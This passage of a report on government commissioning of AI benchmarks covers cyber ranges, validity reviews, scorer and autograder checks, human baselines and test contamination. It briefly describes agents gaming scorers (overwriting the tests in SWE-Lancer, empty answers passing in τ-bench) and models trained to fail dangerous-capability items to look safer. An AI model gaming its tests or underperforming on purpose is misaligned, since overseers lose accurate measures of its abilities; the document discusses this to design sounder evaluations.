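| Defensive monitoring | Rarely any | Realistic tools that may detect the agent |
| Success | Finding a hidden string | Causing an effect, such as getting data out |

Monitoring was probably the most serious gap, since Ghanem said he would first want to check how well an agent could avoid getting caught. He also regretted the lack of dull work. Competition players don't want to spend hours mapping a network and following false leads, so organisers leave this out, although it may be where attackers need the most help. He blamed habit more than the CTF format. A builder could add a monitor or a decoy machine to an existing challenge, but fixing every gap might take as much work as starting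 again.

Ready-made ranges did not solve the problem. The biggest market for them is training people, and a training range often teaches one weakness at a time and limits what the trainee can do, whereas an attacker on a real company network has to explore without knowing which routes lead anywhere. Some other ranges suited the reinforcement learning systems of the early 2020s, which learn by trial and error and get stuck in different places from language models. When software assembles a range from a stock of parts, the contents of the different machines rarely fit together. A document on one machine might reveal how another part of the network is laid out, for example, but someone has to plan such links by hand. Ghanem suspected that few good ranges exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

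AISI decided to run virtual machines on its own servers instead of the simpler containers that most Inspect tasks use. This let it include Windows and ordinary monitoring software. It planned to use the ranges both to inform regulation and other large policy decisions and to advise defenders, which may require different designs. A range for policy decisions should copy the systems whose failure would do the most harm, while a range for advising defenders needs enough detail to show how current models behave and how to detect them.

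This account comes from one team member's February 2025 talk about work still in progress, and the talk included no data comparing CTFs with ranges. The argument for ranges is that they resemble real networks. That is reasonable, but AISI could test it by asking professional attackers whether the same things slow them down in a range as in a client's network. AISI's ranges also did not test whether a model could trick employees once it was inside the network, so a low score would not rule out an attack that relies on deceiving people.

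### What published benchmarks get wrong

A government that adopts a published benchmark also adopts its builder's decisions about what to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to see how good those decisions were. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then excluded another 77 and coded the rest using a common set of questions about the definition of what was being measured, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

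Of the papers, 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only about half of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest have little help in judging whether a model scored higher because it was better or by chance.

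Bean and colleagues also found that builders relied entirely on convenience sampling, or using whatever data are readily available, in 12.3% of cases and combined it with other methods in another 27.0%. That makes 39% in total, although the paper's recommendations mention only the 27%. They give the example of a maths exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score will not predict how well it handles harder ones. Public CTFs have a similar bias, because their authors choose problems that players enjoy.

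The review ends with a checklist under eight headings:

1. define the phenomenon, including what the benchmark excludes
2. measure only that phenomenon, and control for unrelated difficulties such as a strict answer format
3. choose items that represent the whole range of tasks
4. acknowledge the limitations of reused data
5. prepare for contamination
6. use statistics to compare models
7. analyse the errors that models make
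8. justify the benchmark's construct validity.

Bean and colleagues want builders to use the checklist early in the design and to publish their answers, explaining any item they skip. A commissioner could ask every bidder for draft answers. The seventh heading is easy to neglect but very informative. If most failures in our example came from a badly documented command-line tool, the benchmark would be measuring how well AI systems handle poorly documented tools.

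These percentages describe papers at academic conferences, not government benchmarks. The review leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, tests published in specialist venues, and any test that a government keeps secret. Secret tests could be better, because their builders don't need to impress a conference's referees, or worse, because fewer people check them. The exact figures are also uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They probably agreed more easily on whether a paper used a statistical test than on whether a definition was contested.

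*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is more sceptical. It sorts the criticism in about 100 publications into nine problems, including poor records of how the data was made, weak construct validity, neglect of social context, narrow scope, commercial pressure, gaming, and a tendency to treat a test as standard because others cite it. The paper does not speak for the Commission, but its subject directly concerns the Commission because the AI Act refers to benchmarks as a way to classify models that pose systemic risk.

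Eriksson and colleagues give the example of a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. It had learned to recognise the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, and its performance fell by more than 20% after researchers removed the images with drains from the training data. A cyber range could go wrong in the same way if its builder always gave the target machine a similar name, because a model could learn to look for the name. Eriksson and colleagues also cite evidence that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. This correlation is less of a problem for a test of dangerous skills, because a more capable model may well be more dangerous. But if a cyber benchmark ranked models exactly as a general test did, the commissioner should ask what the benchmark adds to justify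 its cost.

The review doesn't show how common these faults are, because it collected criticism by following citations from well-known critical papers and didn't sample benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies and reaches the milder conclusion that scores remain useful evidence, provided that readers consider construct validity, contamination and how the testers ran the benchmark. That seems about right for a government with no better test available.

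### Whether easy scoring decides what gets measured

Benchmark builders tend to favor answers that a machine can mark. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and 41% used nothing else. These figures are consistent with the Network's warning that automation can lead evaluators away from measuring the constructs they care about. But they don't prove it, because some builders may simply be interested in questions with definite answers.

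AISI's experience is better evidence. Its CTFs were attractive partly because they were easy to grade, but they provided little information about stealth or real-world effects. The institute later planned ranges where software could monitor both. So in cyber security the main obstacle seems to be the cost of building something that software can monitor, which a commissioner can cover. Even there, AISI found human grading the quickest way to judge malware written by models, because the models could use so many different techniques. The objection is stronger for constructs such as harmful manipulation, where the effect occurs in a person's mind and no log records it.

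The Network's remedy is to make the choice of automated grading a separate design step, taken once the construct is clear. Civil-society groups want to go further. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations responded to NIST AI 800-2 with the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which asks NIST to recommend human review, red-teaming and field tests alongside benchmarks in high-stakes domains. The letter reports that when NFHA tested whether language models steer home buyers by race, manual checks of the raw data were essential because they exposed invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

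They also argued that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure and why, and that legal and compliance staff should take part. This applies well beyond housing. In our cyber example, someone who has handled real thefts may know better than a software engineer which records criminals want. The letter also calls for benchmarks on discrimination in housing, lending and employment. These would give the government new things to measure, but would not improve CAISI's tests of cyber, biological or chemical risk. A validity checklist can't determine whether the government should measure them, because that is a political choice.

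NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft (AI 200-2) also puts objectives first. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the framework's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". In the assessment, what NIST calls Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, each of which relates to a concept that the organisation wants to measure. In our example, an attack on one range would probably be an Event, the monitoring software a Tool, and the avoidance of detection a Block. A Block with no data would show that the benchmark had missed part of the construct.

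The draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. According to Marks, NIST's answer is to combine several methods and include real-world testing. He welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests because organisations tend to turn such lists into box-ticking. This flexibility suits a company assessing its own system but is less helpful to governments that want to compare results, since two of them could follow the framework faithfully and end up with different benchmarks.

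A commissioner could apply most of this advice in one page of the specification. The page would list each part of the construct next to the evidence that will cover it, and mark the parts that no program can score. For those parts, the commissioner could pay specialists to read a sample of transcripts, or state in the claim that the benchmark doesn't cover them.

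## Checking a benchmark on delivery: items, scorers and human baselines

A builder can follow the specification closely and still deliver an item that nobody can solve, or a scorer that gives marks for an empty answer. The commissioner should check for these faults before it makes the final payment, while the builder still has a reason to fix them. If it waits until a developer has sent in a new model, it may have only a few days to find them.

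### Six checks, in order

Each check below assumes that the item has passed the earlier ones, since there is no point in reading a model's failed attempts at an impossible task. The web item from the first section, where the model must get past a login page to find a flag, shows what the checks can catch.

1. Someone who did not build the item solves it with only the instructions, tools and time that the model will get. The web server may not start, or the command line may lack a program that the attack needs.
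2. The commissioner runs the builder's reference solution through the scorer. A correct flag may still get 0 if, for example, the scorer expects it without the brackets around it.
3. The commissioner submits answers that deserve no marks, such as an empty one, a copy of the instructions, or a list of every plausible answer.
4. A reader compares the instructions with the scorer and looks for anything that the scorer demands but the instructions don't mention.
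5. A second expert answers the item without seeing the answer key, and the two experts settle any disagreement.
6. The commissioner runs the benchmark on a few models and reads the transcripts of passes as well as failures.

The first check takes the most work because it has to cover every item. If 5 of 50 items are impossible, even a perfect model scores only 90%, and a reader could mistake the missing 10% for a weakness in the model. The attempts made for this check can also count towards the human baseline.

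The fourth matters most for open questions. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain how AISI matches its questions to its marking guidance. If the guidance requires two of five possible points, the question has to ask for two. If the question asks only for the name of the prime minister, the guidance shouldn't add the date of the election, because an autograder may then mark down an answer that gives just the name. AISI usually has people or models answer the questions, then revises the questions and guidance together, and repeats this two or three times. If an answer is hard to grade, AISI takes that as a sign that the guidance needs work.

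For the web item, the fifth check is almost trivial because the flag is a fixed string. It matters much more in chemistry or biology, where the answer key may be one specialist's opinion. If a second expert disagrees with the key, the key may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous, or the second expert may have made a mistake, so the commissioner may need a third expert.

### What AISI required of bounty builders

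The standard that Black and colleagues wrote for AISI's bounty covers some of these checks, but it only recommends others or leaves them out.

| Check | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Items are solvable | A person or a frontier model has completed one item, or one in each category | Nothing further |
| Reference solution passes | No separate rule | An automated test that completes at least one item from start to finish |
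| Empty or trivial answer fails | Small automated tests of any custom scorer, with no rule on what they include | Nothing further |
| Instructions match the scorer | No rule | No needlessly strict answer format |
| Second expert agrees | No rule | Asking an expert how they would do the task |
| Pilot run | A run on a frontier model, with a manual check for technical failures | Transcripts in which the model's decisions are easy to follow |

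Requiring only one solved item is a weak check, because the builder chooses which one. In a benchmark of 50 items without categories, the other 49 could be impossible to solve. The rule made more sense for the bounty's small tasks, which AISI reviewed itself. A commissioner buying a large benchmark should ask for more, as DSIT did when it required a solver for every task in its cyber ranges.

I would also make the expert consultation compulsory. Black and colleagues warn that experts often have their own tools and methods, which can make a task much easier than it looks. A builder who doesn't ask about them may give the model worse tools than a real attacker would have, and the model will score too low.

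The manual check in the pilot run has a similar purpose. It is meant to find connection errors, faulty tools and other failures that could make a model underperform. The standard does not call for the builder to identify passes that the model didn't earn.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Unearned passes are common in published benchmarks. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), four of whom worked at AISI, studied 17 benchmarks for AI agents that leading companies used or that had won academic prizes. They drew on the faults they found and on good practice from software testing to write the three-part Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

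The first part covers task validity, meaning that a model can complete the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. The web item with an unprotected flag file would fail this part, and so would an item whose server never started. The checks include fixing the versions of all tools, clearing out old data between attempts, keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them, and providing an automatic solver. They also include looking for odd results in pilot runs. If agents always fail an easy item, the item may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard ones, they may have found a shortcut.

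Outcome validity, the second part, means that the scorer gives a pass if and only if the model has completed the task. How to check this depends on the kind of answer. For example, a scorer that searches a text for the right phrase has to handle the word "not" in front of it, and one that inspects a computer after an attack has to detect every state that a successful attack could leave behind.

The third part is about reporting. Builders should publish the items and the scorer, state which flaws remain and how much they affect the scores, and give baselines and measures of uncertainty.

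Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The table shows the size of some of the errors.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests that mark its code | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
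| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | Scores about 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an autograder that nobody had validated | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | The websites had changed since the builders wrote the tasks | Scores about 28 percentage points too low |

τ-bench includes some requests that an airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to leave the booking alone, but the scorer only checked that the booking hadn't changed, so an agent that returned an empty response passed these items. That agent scored higher overall than one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Submitting an empty answer to every item, as in the third check above, would have exposed the fault in minutes.

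The OSWorld figure of 28 points may be too large. Changed websites broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks, or 28%, so the agent's score would be 28 points too low only if the agent could have solved all 13. A commissioner can avoid this problem by refusing any item that depends on a live website.

These ten benchmarks were popular and had public code, and the companies used them between January 2024 and March 2025. We can't infer from them what share of government benchmarks have similar faults, and their maintainers may have fixed some of the faults since. But popular public benchmarks have many users who might notice a fault, so a government shouldn't assume that a private one with three or four users has fewer. The checklist also seems to help during construction. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

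A government that keeps its items secret will deliberately fail the checklist item on publishing them. If the contract allows, it can partly replace public scrutiny by letting a team from another institute inspect the items in confidence. It can still state known flaws while keeping the items secret, but eight of the ten benchmarks had no such statement.

Some builders now report their own results against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which describes a benchmark where agents try to improve on published research, gives one of the fuller accounts. It reports that a pilot study exposed shortcuts, which the builders then closed. A separate agent computes the scores on data that the tested agent can't see, and another reads every transcript for signs of cheating. A builder's own assessment gives the commissioner a list of claims to test, but it doesn't replace the commissioner's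 assessment.

### Why a small scoring error matters on a hard benchmark

Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and the scorer passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the model gives 20 right answers and 980 wrong ones. The scorer passes all 20 right answers and 49 of the wrong ones, so the reported success rate is 6.9%, more than three times the true rate.

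If *p* is the true success rate, *s* the share of right answers that the scorer passes, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes, then:

reported rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The same scorer would do little harm on an easier benchmark, where a model that succeeds half the time would score 52.5%. Rejecting correct answers does more harm on easier benchmarks. A scorer that rejects a tenth of them would lower a true rate of 80% to 72%, but would lower 2% only to 1.8%. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often very hard for the first models that take them, so false passes are the greater concern at delivery.

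A commissioner that knows the scorer's error rates can rearrange the formula and recover the true rate:

*p* = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

With the figures above, this gives (0.069 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or 2%. But a small error in *f* changes the result a lot. If the commissioner had measured *f* as 4%, it would have calculated a true rate of about 3%, and if it had measured 6%, about 1%. Fixing the scorer is therefore usually better than correcting for its errors afterward.

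The same arithmetic can help specialists choose which transcripts to read. If they have time for 69 of the 1,000, a random selection would contain about three false passes, whereas the 69 passes contain all 49. They should read the passes first and then a sample of the failures, since any right answers that the scorer rejected will be among the failures.

### Validating an autograder against human marks

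Such errors are much harder to find when the scorer is a language model. Black and colleagues advised bounty builders to use a model only to compare an answer's content with the correct answer, and discouraged them from asking it for a numerical rating, because such ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias. AISI's chemistry and biology tests nevertheless include long answers that have to be graded but have no single correct form.

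*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how AISI tried to get a reliable autograder. In each task, a model writes step-by-step instructions for a scientific procedure that an expert would need several hours to plan. Specialists write a rubric with scores from 0 to 10, in which each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The autograder works up from the lowest level until the answer fails to meet a requirement, then awards the last level the answer satisfied. A score of 5 or more means the procedure could feasibly work. The autograder marks each answer ten times, and AISI takes the median so that one odd mark has little effect.

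The autograder still produces a numerical rating, but it does so by checking stated requirements, which is closer to the use that Black and colleagues allow. A second score gives one to four points for each requirement, regardless of its position in the rubric, which distinguishes an answer that misses one early requirement from one that is poor throughout.

AISI then randomly picks five answers per task from those the autograder rated feasible, and two human experts mark them. In a harmless example about genetically modifying petunias, the autograder rated as feasible 86% of the answers from o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model. Experts marked a small sample of the tested models' passing answers and downgraded more than 70% of them.

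Most of the trouble seems to have come from the rubric's requirement to name the exact piece of DNA that would carry the new gene. The autograder often accepted a generic description instead. Marking each answer ten times doesn't help with a mistake like this, because the autograder makes it every time. The experts have to decide whether the name matters. They can remove the requirement if it doesn't, or add a line to the rubric ruling out generic descriptions if it does.

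The 70% doesn't measure how many of the answers would have worked. An answer that drops from 8 to 6 is still feasible, and the sample was small. More importantly, the experts had to follow the rubric, so they tested whether the autograder applied it correctly, not whether the rubric was right. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that an answer using a valid method missing from the rubric would get a low score. AISI wouldn't catch that error, because it sends experts only the answers that passed.

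AISI has a broader procedure for its shorter open questions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen measure how often the autograder agrees with experts, and whether it scores answers from some models, or from people, more generously than the experts do. The second measure matters when a government compares models, since an autograder that scores all of them equally strictly may still rank them correctly. They found no sign that autograders favoured their own answers.

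AISI measures agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It suits these grades because it treats confusing "correct" with "incorrect" as worse than confusing "correct" with "partially correct". Simple percentages can mislead on hard benchmarks. If 95% of answers are wrong, an autograder that fails every answer is useless but still agrees with the experts 95% of the time. AISI's finished question sets typically reach an alpha of 0.75–0.90.

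*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses a related measure, Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Its autograder agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases and had a kappa of 0.667, which implies that they would have agreed in half the cases by chance. The autograder tended to do worse on measures where the experts also disagreed with each other. A better autograder won't help much there, and the commissioner should revisit its definition of what it wants to measure.

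An autograder that works well on current models may fail on later ones, because better models write longer and more plausible answers. When a new system is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar model family, AISI therefore has experts grade 50 of its answers per benchmark. This is a reasonable routine check, but it can miss rare errors. Even if all 50 answers were wrong, an autograder that passes 5% of wrong answers would have an 8% chance of passing none of them, so the check would find no errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses the average difference between human and automated marks on a sample to correct the automated score for the whole benchmark.

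Commissioners don't need to pay for an elaborate autograder. In RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, giving the model a single rubric reduced grading error by 9–25 percentage points, more than complicated systems that split up the criteria or optimised the prompt automatically. In several cases the single-rubric autograder matched or beat non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. This is a good reason to replace non-expert graders, but it doesn't show that an autograder can replace the specialists who validate it.

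### Whom to compare the model with

Even a correct score of 30% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same items. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen advise evaluators to agree on the comparison group with the people who will use the results, and to decide in advance whether a model that beats this group would be concerning. Experts with plenty of time and web access show roughly the best that people can do, while novices in a hurry are closer to an ordinary user working without AI.

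For the data theft example in the previous section, the commissioner could use both novices and professional attackers. The novices would show what an unskilled gang could already do, and the professionals would show whether the model could replace a skilled member of the gang. A cross-section of the public would be less useful, because most people would probably score zero on a company network. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, which suits its aim of comparing AI with human abilities in general.

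The participants should have the same instructions, time and tools as the model, or the builder should report the differences. AI assistants make this difficult, because skilled people now use them in their normal work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which agents build other agents, let the two participants on each task use an AI coding assistant. Its human scores therefore measure people working with an AI. That may be the right comparison for an employer, but it can't show how much a model adds to what people can do alone. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in AI research, an AI wrote the code for the 24 experts, but they had to design the experiments and interpret the results themselves.

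Pay also affects human baselines. AISI found that paying a basic fee per answer, with a bonus for correct ones, led some people to type a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard and move on. Before a large study, its staff now ask colleagues how they would get the money without doing the work. METR also paid bonuses for the baselines it used in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for succeeding and for being faster than others, but it recorded participants' screens and audio, which makes cheating easier to spot.

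The number of participants needed depends partly on how precise a comparison the commissioner needs and partly on how it will combine their scores. TasteVal had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best result as its baseline. This standard is demanding, and it rises with the number of experts. If each expert has a 30% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two experts and 83% with five. Two benchmarks described as comparing models with "the best human" may therefore use very different standards.

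### Estimates and measurements

A builder who can't afford a human baseline may instead estimate how long a professional would need. This is cheap, but the builder already knows the solution and can easily forget how long it takes to find. Measurement can also show that most professionals don't finish at all, which the builder would never put in an estimate.

METR's study had to use both measured and estimated human times. It kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460 and used them to calculate the time for each task that someone had completed. The rest included failures, attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, and attempts at tasks outside the study. Where nobody had succeeded, METR estimated the time by hand. Those tasks are likely to be among the hardest, so the estimates are probably mostly for tasks where a government most wants to know how a model compares with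 people. A commissioner should require the builder to label every estimate and name the person who made it.

Measured times also leave out the hours of people who gave up, because they come only from those who succeeded. If one of four specialists finishes in three hours and the others fail after eight, "a three-hour task" is a misleading description. The builder should report the success rate next to the time.

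### A well-documented expert baseline

SecureBio, which is bringing its biological tests into the European Commission's framework, has published an unusually complete human baseline for another of its benchmarks. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested people and AI agents on three computer-based tasks in dual-use biology, which can serve useful or harmful ends. ABC-Bench is unrelated to the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. OpenAI and Anthropic have used the tasks to test their models.

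The participants had a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, with at least one year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of programming in Python. SecureBio checked their CVs. Participants had up to five hours for each task and were paid $200 for each one they finished. They were not allowed to use AI, and SecureBio enforced this by taking screenshots and comparing the participants' answers with those from models.

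Between 9 and 13 people attempted each task. Their average scores were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1, so a builder who assumed that a qualified biologist would pass would have been badly wrong. Every model tested beat the median expert on all three tasks.

The detail that Liu and colleagues provide also shows the baseline's limits. The participants spent 175 hours in total, or 4.9 hours per attempt across the 34 attempts that counted and the two incomplete ones that the researchers excluded. Almost everyone must have used nearly all of the five hours, so the experts might have scored much higher with another day. The fee works out at about $41 an hour, well below the £100–200 that AISI offered people to build tasks, and it did not depend on the quality of the answer. Liu and colleagues also corrected simple typing errors in the participants' code before scoring it, which helped the humans.

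The results therefore support the claim that these models do better than a typical qualified biologist can in five hours. For some threats, the more relevant comparison may be a determined expert with a month, and the results don't show that the models do better than such an expert.

### How weak published baselines are

Few benchmarks provide this much information, and many have no human baseline at all. *AppSci-Bench* notes, citing Zhu and colleagues, that agent benchmarks rarely include baselines without AI. In its otherwise careful self-assessment, *Automating ML for Science* names the lack of a baseline from human researchers as its main gap.

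A human baseline with many attempts may come from a small or unknown number of people. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning, collected 733 human attempts through the researchers' professional networks. The paper reports 31 records of participation but acknowledges that some may belong to the same person, because its two sources of data did not share an identifier. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a few unusually fast people supplied half the times.

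It is easier to recruit large groups online. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, at £15 an hour. They had passed a screening for work on AI, and the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. On average, each person answered 18 questions in 53 minutes, or about one every three minutes, and could get help from AI tools. This is a sound way to measure quick work by capable members of the public, but it would provide very little evidence about skilled attackers.

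Poor records also limit what later researchers can do. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) aimed to compare models with different groups of people. One existing benchmark had results from 189 residents of the United States and Britain, but without data on the individuals, the paper couldn't divide them by education or age. A government that pays for a baseline should therefore ask for anonymised results for each person, not just the average.

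*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what developers should disclose about human baselines for chemical and biological tests. They should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and their results, along with any differences between their test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why, offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement, and describe how it obtained that reference.

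*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them. The reports are over a year old and predate the standard, so they show how developers reported without a list to follow. A commissioner can avoid the problem by copying the list into the contract and withholding payment for the baseline until the builder has reported every detail on it.

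## Keeping test items out of training data

A benchmark that passes every check on delivery can still become useless if its items get into a developer's training data. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

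In a test of dangerous skills, a score inflated by contamination produces a false alarm, which no developer wants. But a developer that had the items could also train its model to refuse or fail those specific items, making it look safer than it is. A commissioner should therefore check whether scores on leaked items are too low as well as too high.

### How items leak

Many academic builders publish their items. The usual safeguard is a canary, a unique random string that the builder puts in every file. A developer can search its training data for the string and drop any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was almost certainly trained on such a document. But filtering depends on the developer's cooperation, and it fails when someone copies a question into a forum post without the string. A builder can also publish some items and keep the rest private, which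 protects the private ones from web crawlers but not from the other routes into training data described below.

People who solve an item may post their solution online, as players of public capture-the-flag challenges do. A commissioner that pays people to attempt its items for a human baseline can make them promise not to write about the items. It can also change the flag in a public challenge so that a model can't pass by reciting the old one, but the model can still learn the steps from an online walkthrough, so the only real remedy is to write a new challenge.

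Contractors may have copies of test items on laptops, in emails and in backups. Secrecy terms can require them to delete these copies, but item writers may still remember the items. Truong and colleagues raise a related concern about Scale AI, which supplies training data to clients and also ranks models on private benchmarks. Even if Scale never reuses an item, its training data and its tests may share patterns that give its clients an advantage.

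The hardest leak to prevent happens during testing. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send it the full text of every question, and the servers can log every word. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American university admissions test, where candidates can remember only a little of what they saw. For example, Scale presumably sent all 600 DualChem questions to several developers when it tested frontier models on them. It didn't need to send the answers, but a developer could hire chemists to write them.

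The usual safeguard is no-retention access, also called zero logging, in which the developer agrees not to store the tester's requests. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), who work for Google, write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such protocols and contracts have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. A tester usually can't inspect a developer's logs to confirm that the prompts stayed confidential. Developers may also keep requests that their misuse filters flag. These filters are designed to catch questions about weapons, so the agreement has to cover the filters' records too.

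### Testing inside an enclave

Open-weight models avoid this problem because the tester can run them on its own computers. But developers of closed models rarely hand over the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, knew of no outside evaluator that had received a frontier model's weights in order to protect a benchmark. They propose that both sides put their secrets into an enclave, a machine whose processor encrypts everything in memory so that even the cloud company can't read it. The test has five steps:

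1. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This side can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
2. The processor signs a fingerprint of the software on the machine. Each side compares this with the fingerprint of the public source code, which anyone can rebuild.
3. The developer uploads its model and the tester uploads its items. No code runs until both sides approve it.
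4. If either side wants to hide part of its code, that part may only use functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the scores to the tester and shuts down.

Trask and colleagues ran the first such test of a developer's closed model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One pilot used private items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. In another, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues reported that the method added less than 5% to the computing needed. AISI and the developer Anthropic had tried the same software in 2024, but only with GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of a biology dataset. The model and the data were both public, so the trial didn't protect any real secrets, according to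 OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

A tester who uses an enclave no longer has to trust the developer's promise about its logs, but must trust the cloud company and the chip maker not to collude. In the pilots, Google owned both the cloud and the model, so it would have needed only the chip maker's help to read the items. A cautious government could rent the enclave from another company. The method may also be hard to use for agents on a cyber range, because it works by preventing hidden code from contacting other machines. And if the tester receives only total scores, as in Trask and colleagues' outline, it can't read the transcripts to find unearned passes. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined, which makes the software, so a trial by a government with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

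### How to detect contamination

An overlap search looks for long sequences of words that appear in both a test item and the training data. OpenAI used this method for GPT-3 in 2020. A match is direct evidence that the item was in the training data. But usually only the developer has that data, so a government might have to give the developer its secret items to search for. The search also misses paraphrased items (Xiao and Cheng, 2026, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*).

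A memorisation probe tests the model itself for signs that it has seen an item. If the developer reveals the probability the model assigns to each word, the tester can check whether the probabilities are suspiciously high for the item's text. Otherwise, the tester can hide part of the item that nobody could work out from the rest, such as a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and ask the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden parts correctly far more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. But some of the new questions seem to have contained patterns that made guessing easier, so a correct guess doesn't prove that the model has seen an item.

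*Excess Separability* (2026) describes a probe of a model's internal activity and advises against using it to judge single items, because the readings are too noisy. Comparing groups of items is more reliable but can still mislead. Easy questions are often short and formulaic, which makes them more likely to recur online, so a model may do better on "memorised" items simply because they are easier. The paper suggests matching the groups for difficulty, using older models that can't have seen the benchmark. Even then, a clean result doesn't prove that the model never saw the items. Xiao and Cheng cite work showing that a dishonest developer can evade detection and that later training can hide the signs.

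The most practical method for a commissioner is a twin set, which consists of new items that the builder writes to the same specification and the same difficulty, and that no model has received. Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 old items and 70% on 200 new ones. The gap is 10 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.084, or about 8 points

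The true gap is therefore probably between 2 and 18 points. This is fairly good evidence that the model does better on the old items, but the gap could be trivial or very large. With 50 items in each set, the margin of error would be about 17 points, and a 10-point gap would be weak evidence.

The new items might also be harder. To check, the commissioner can run both sets on a model that finished training before anyone wrote either. If this model scores 60% on the old items and 57% on the new ones, difficulty probably accounts for about 3 points of the 10-point gap. That estimate is also uncertain, so using several old models would be better.

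Xiao and Cheng show that paraphrased questions can be much harder than the originals. They compared models' accuracy on the two versions, using other researchers' published results for four public benchmarks. On HellaSwag, in which models choose the most plausible ending to a short text, even clean models did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases. Without a correction for this difference, the method would have flagged almost every model.

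After the correction, models that researchers had deliberately trained on the original test items gained about 19 points from the leak on average. The method did not detect models trained on the paraphrases, because they did no better on the original wording. Comparing with scores on entirely new questions did detect them, so a commissioner should pay for new items instead of just rewording the old ones.

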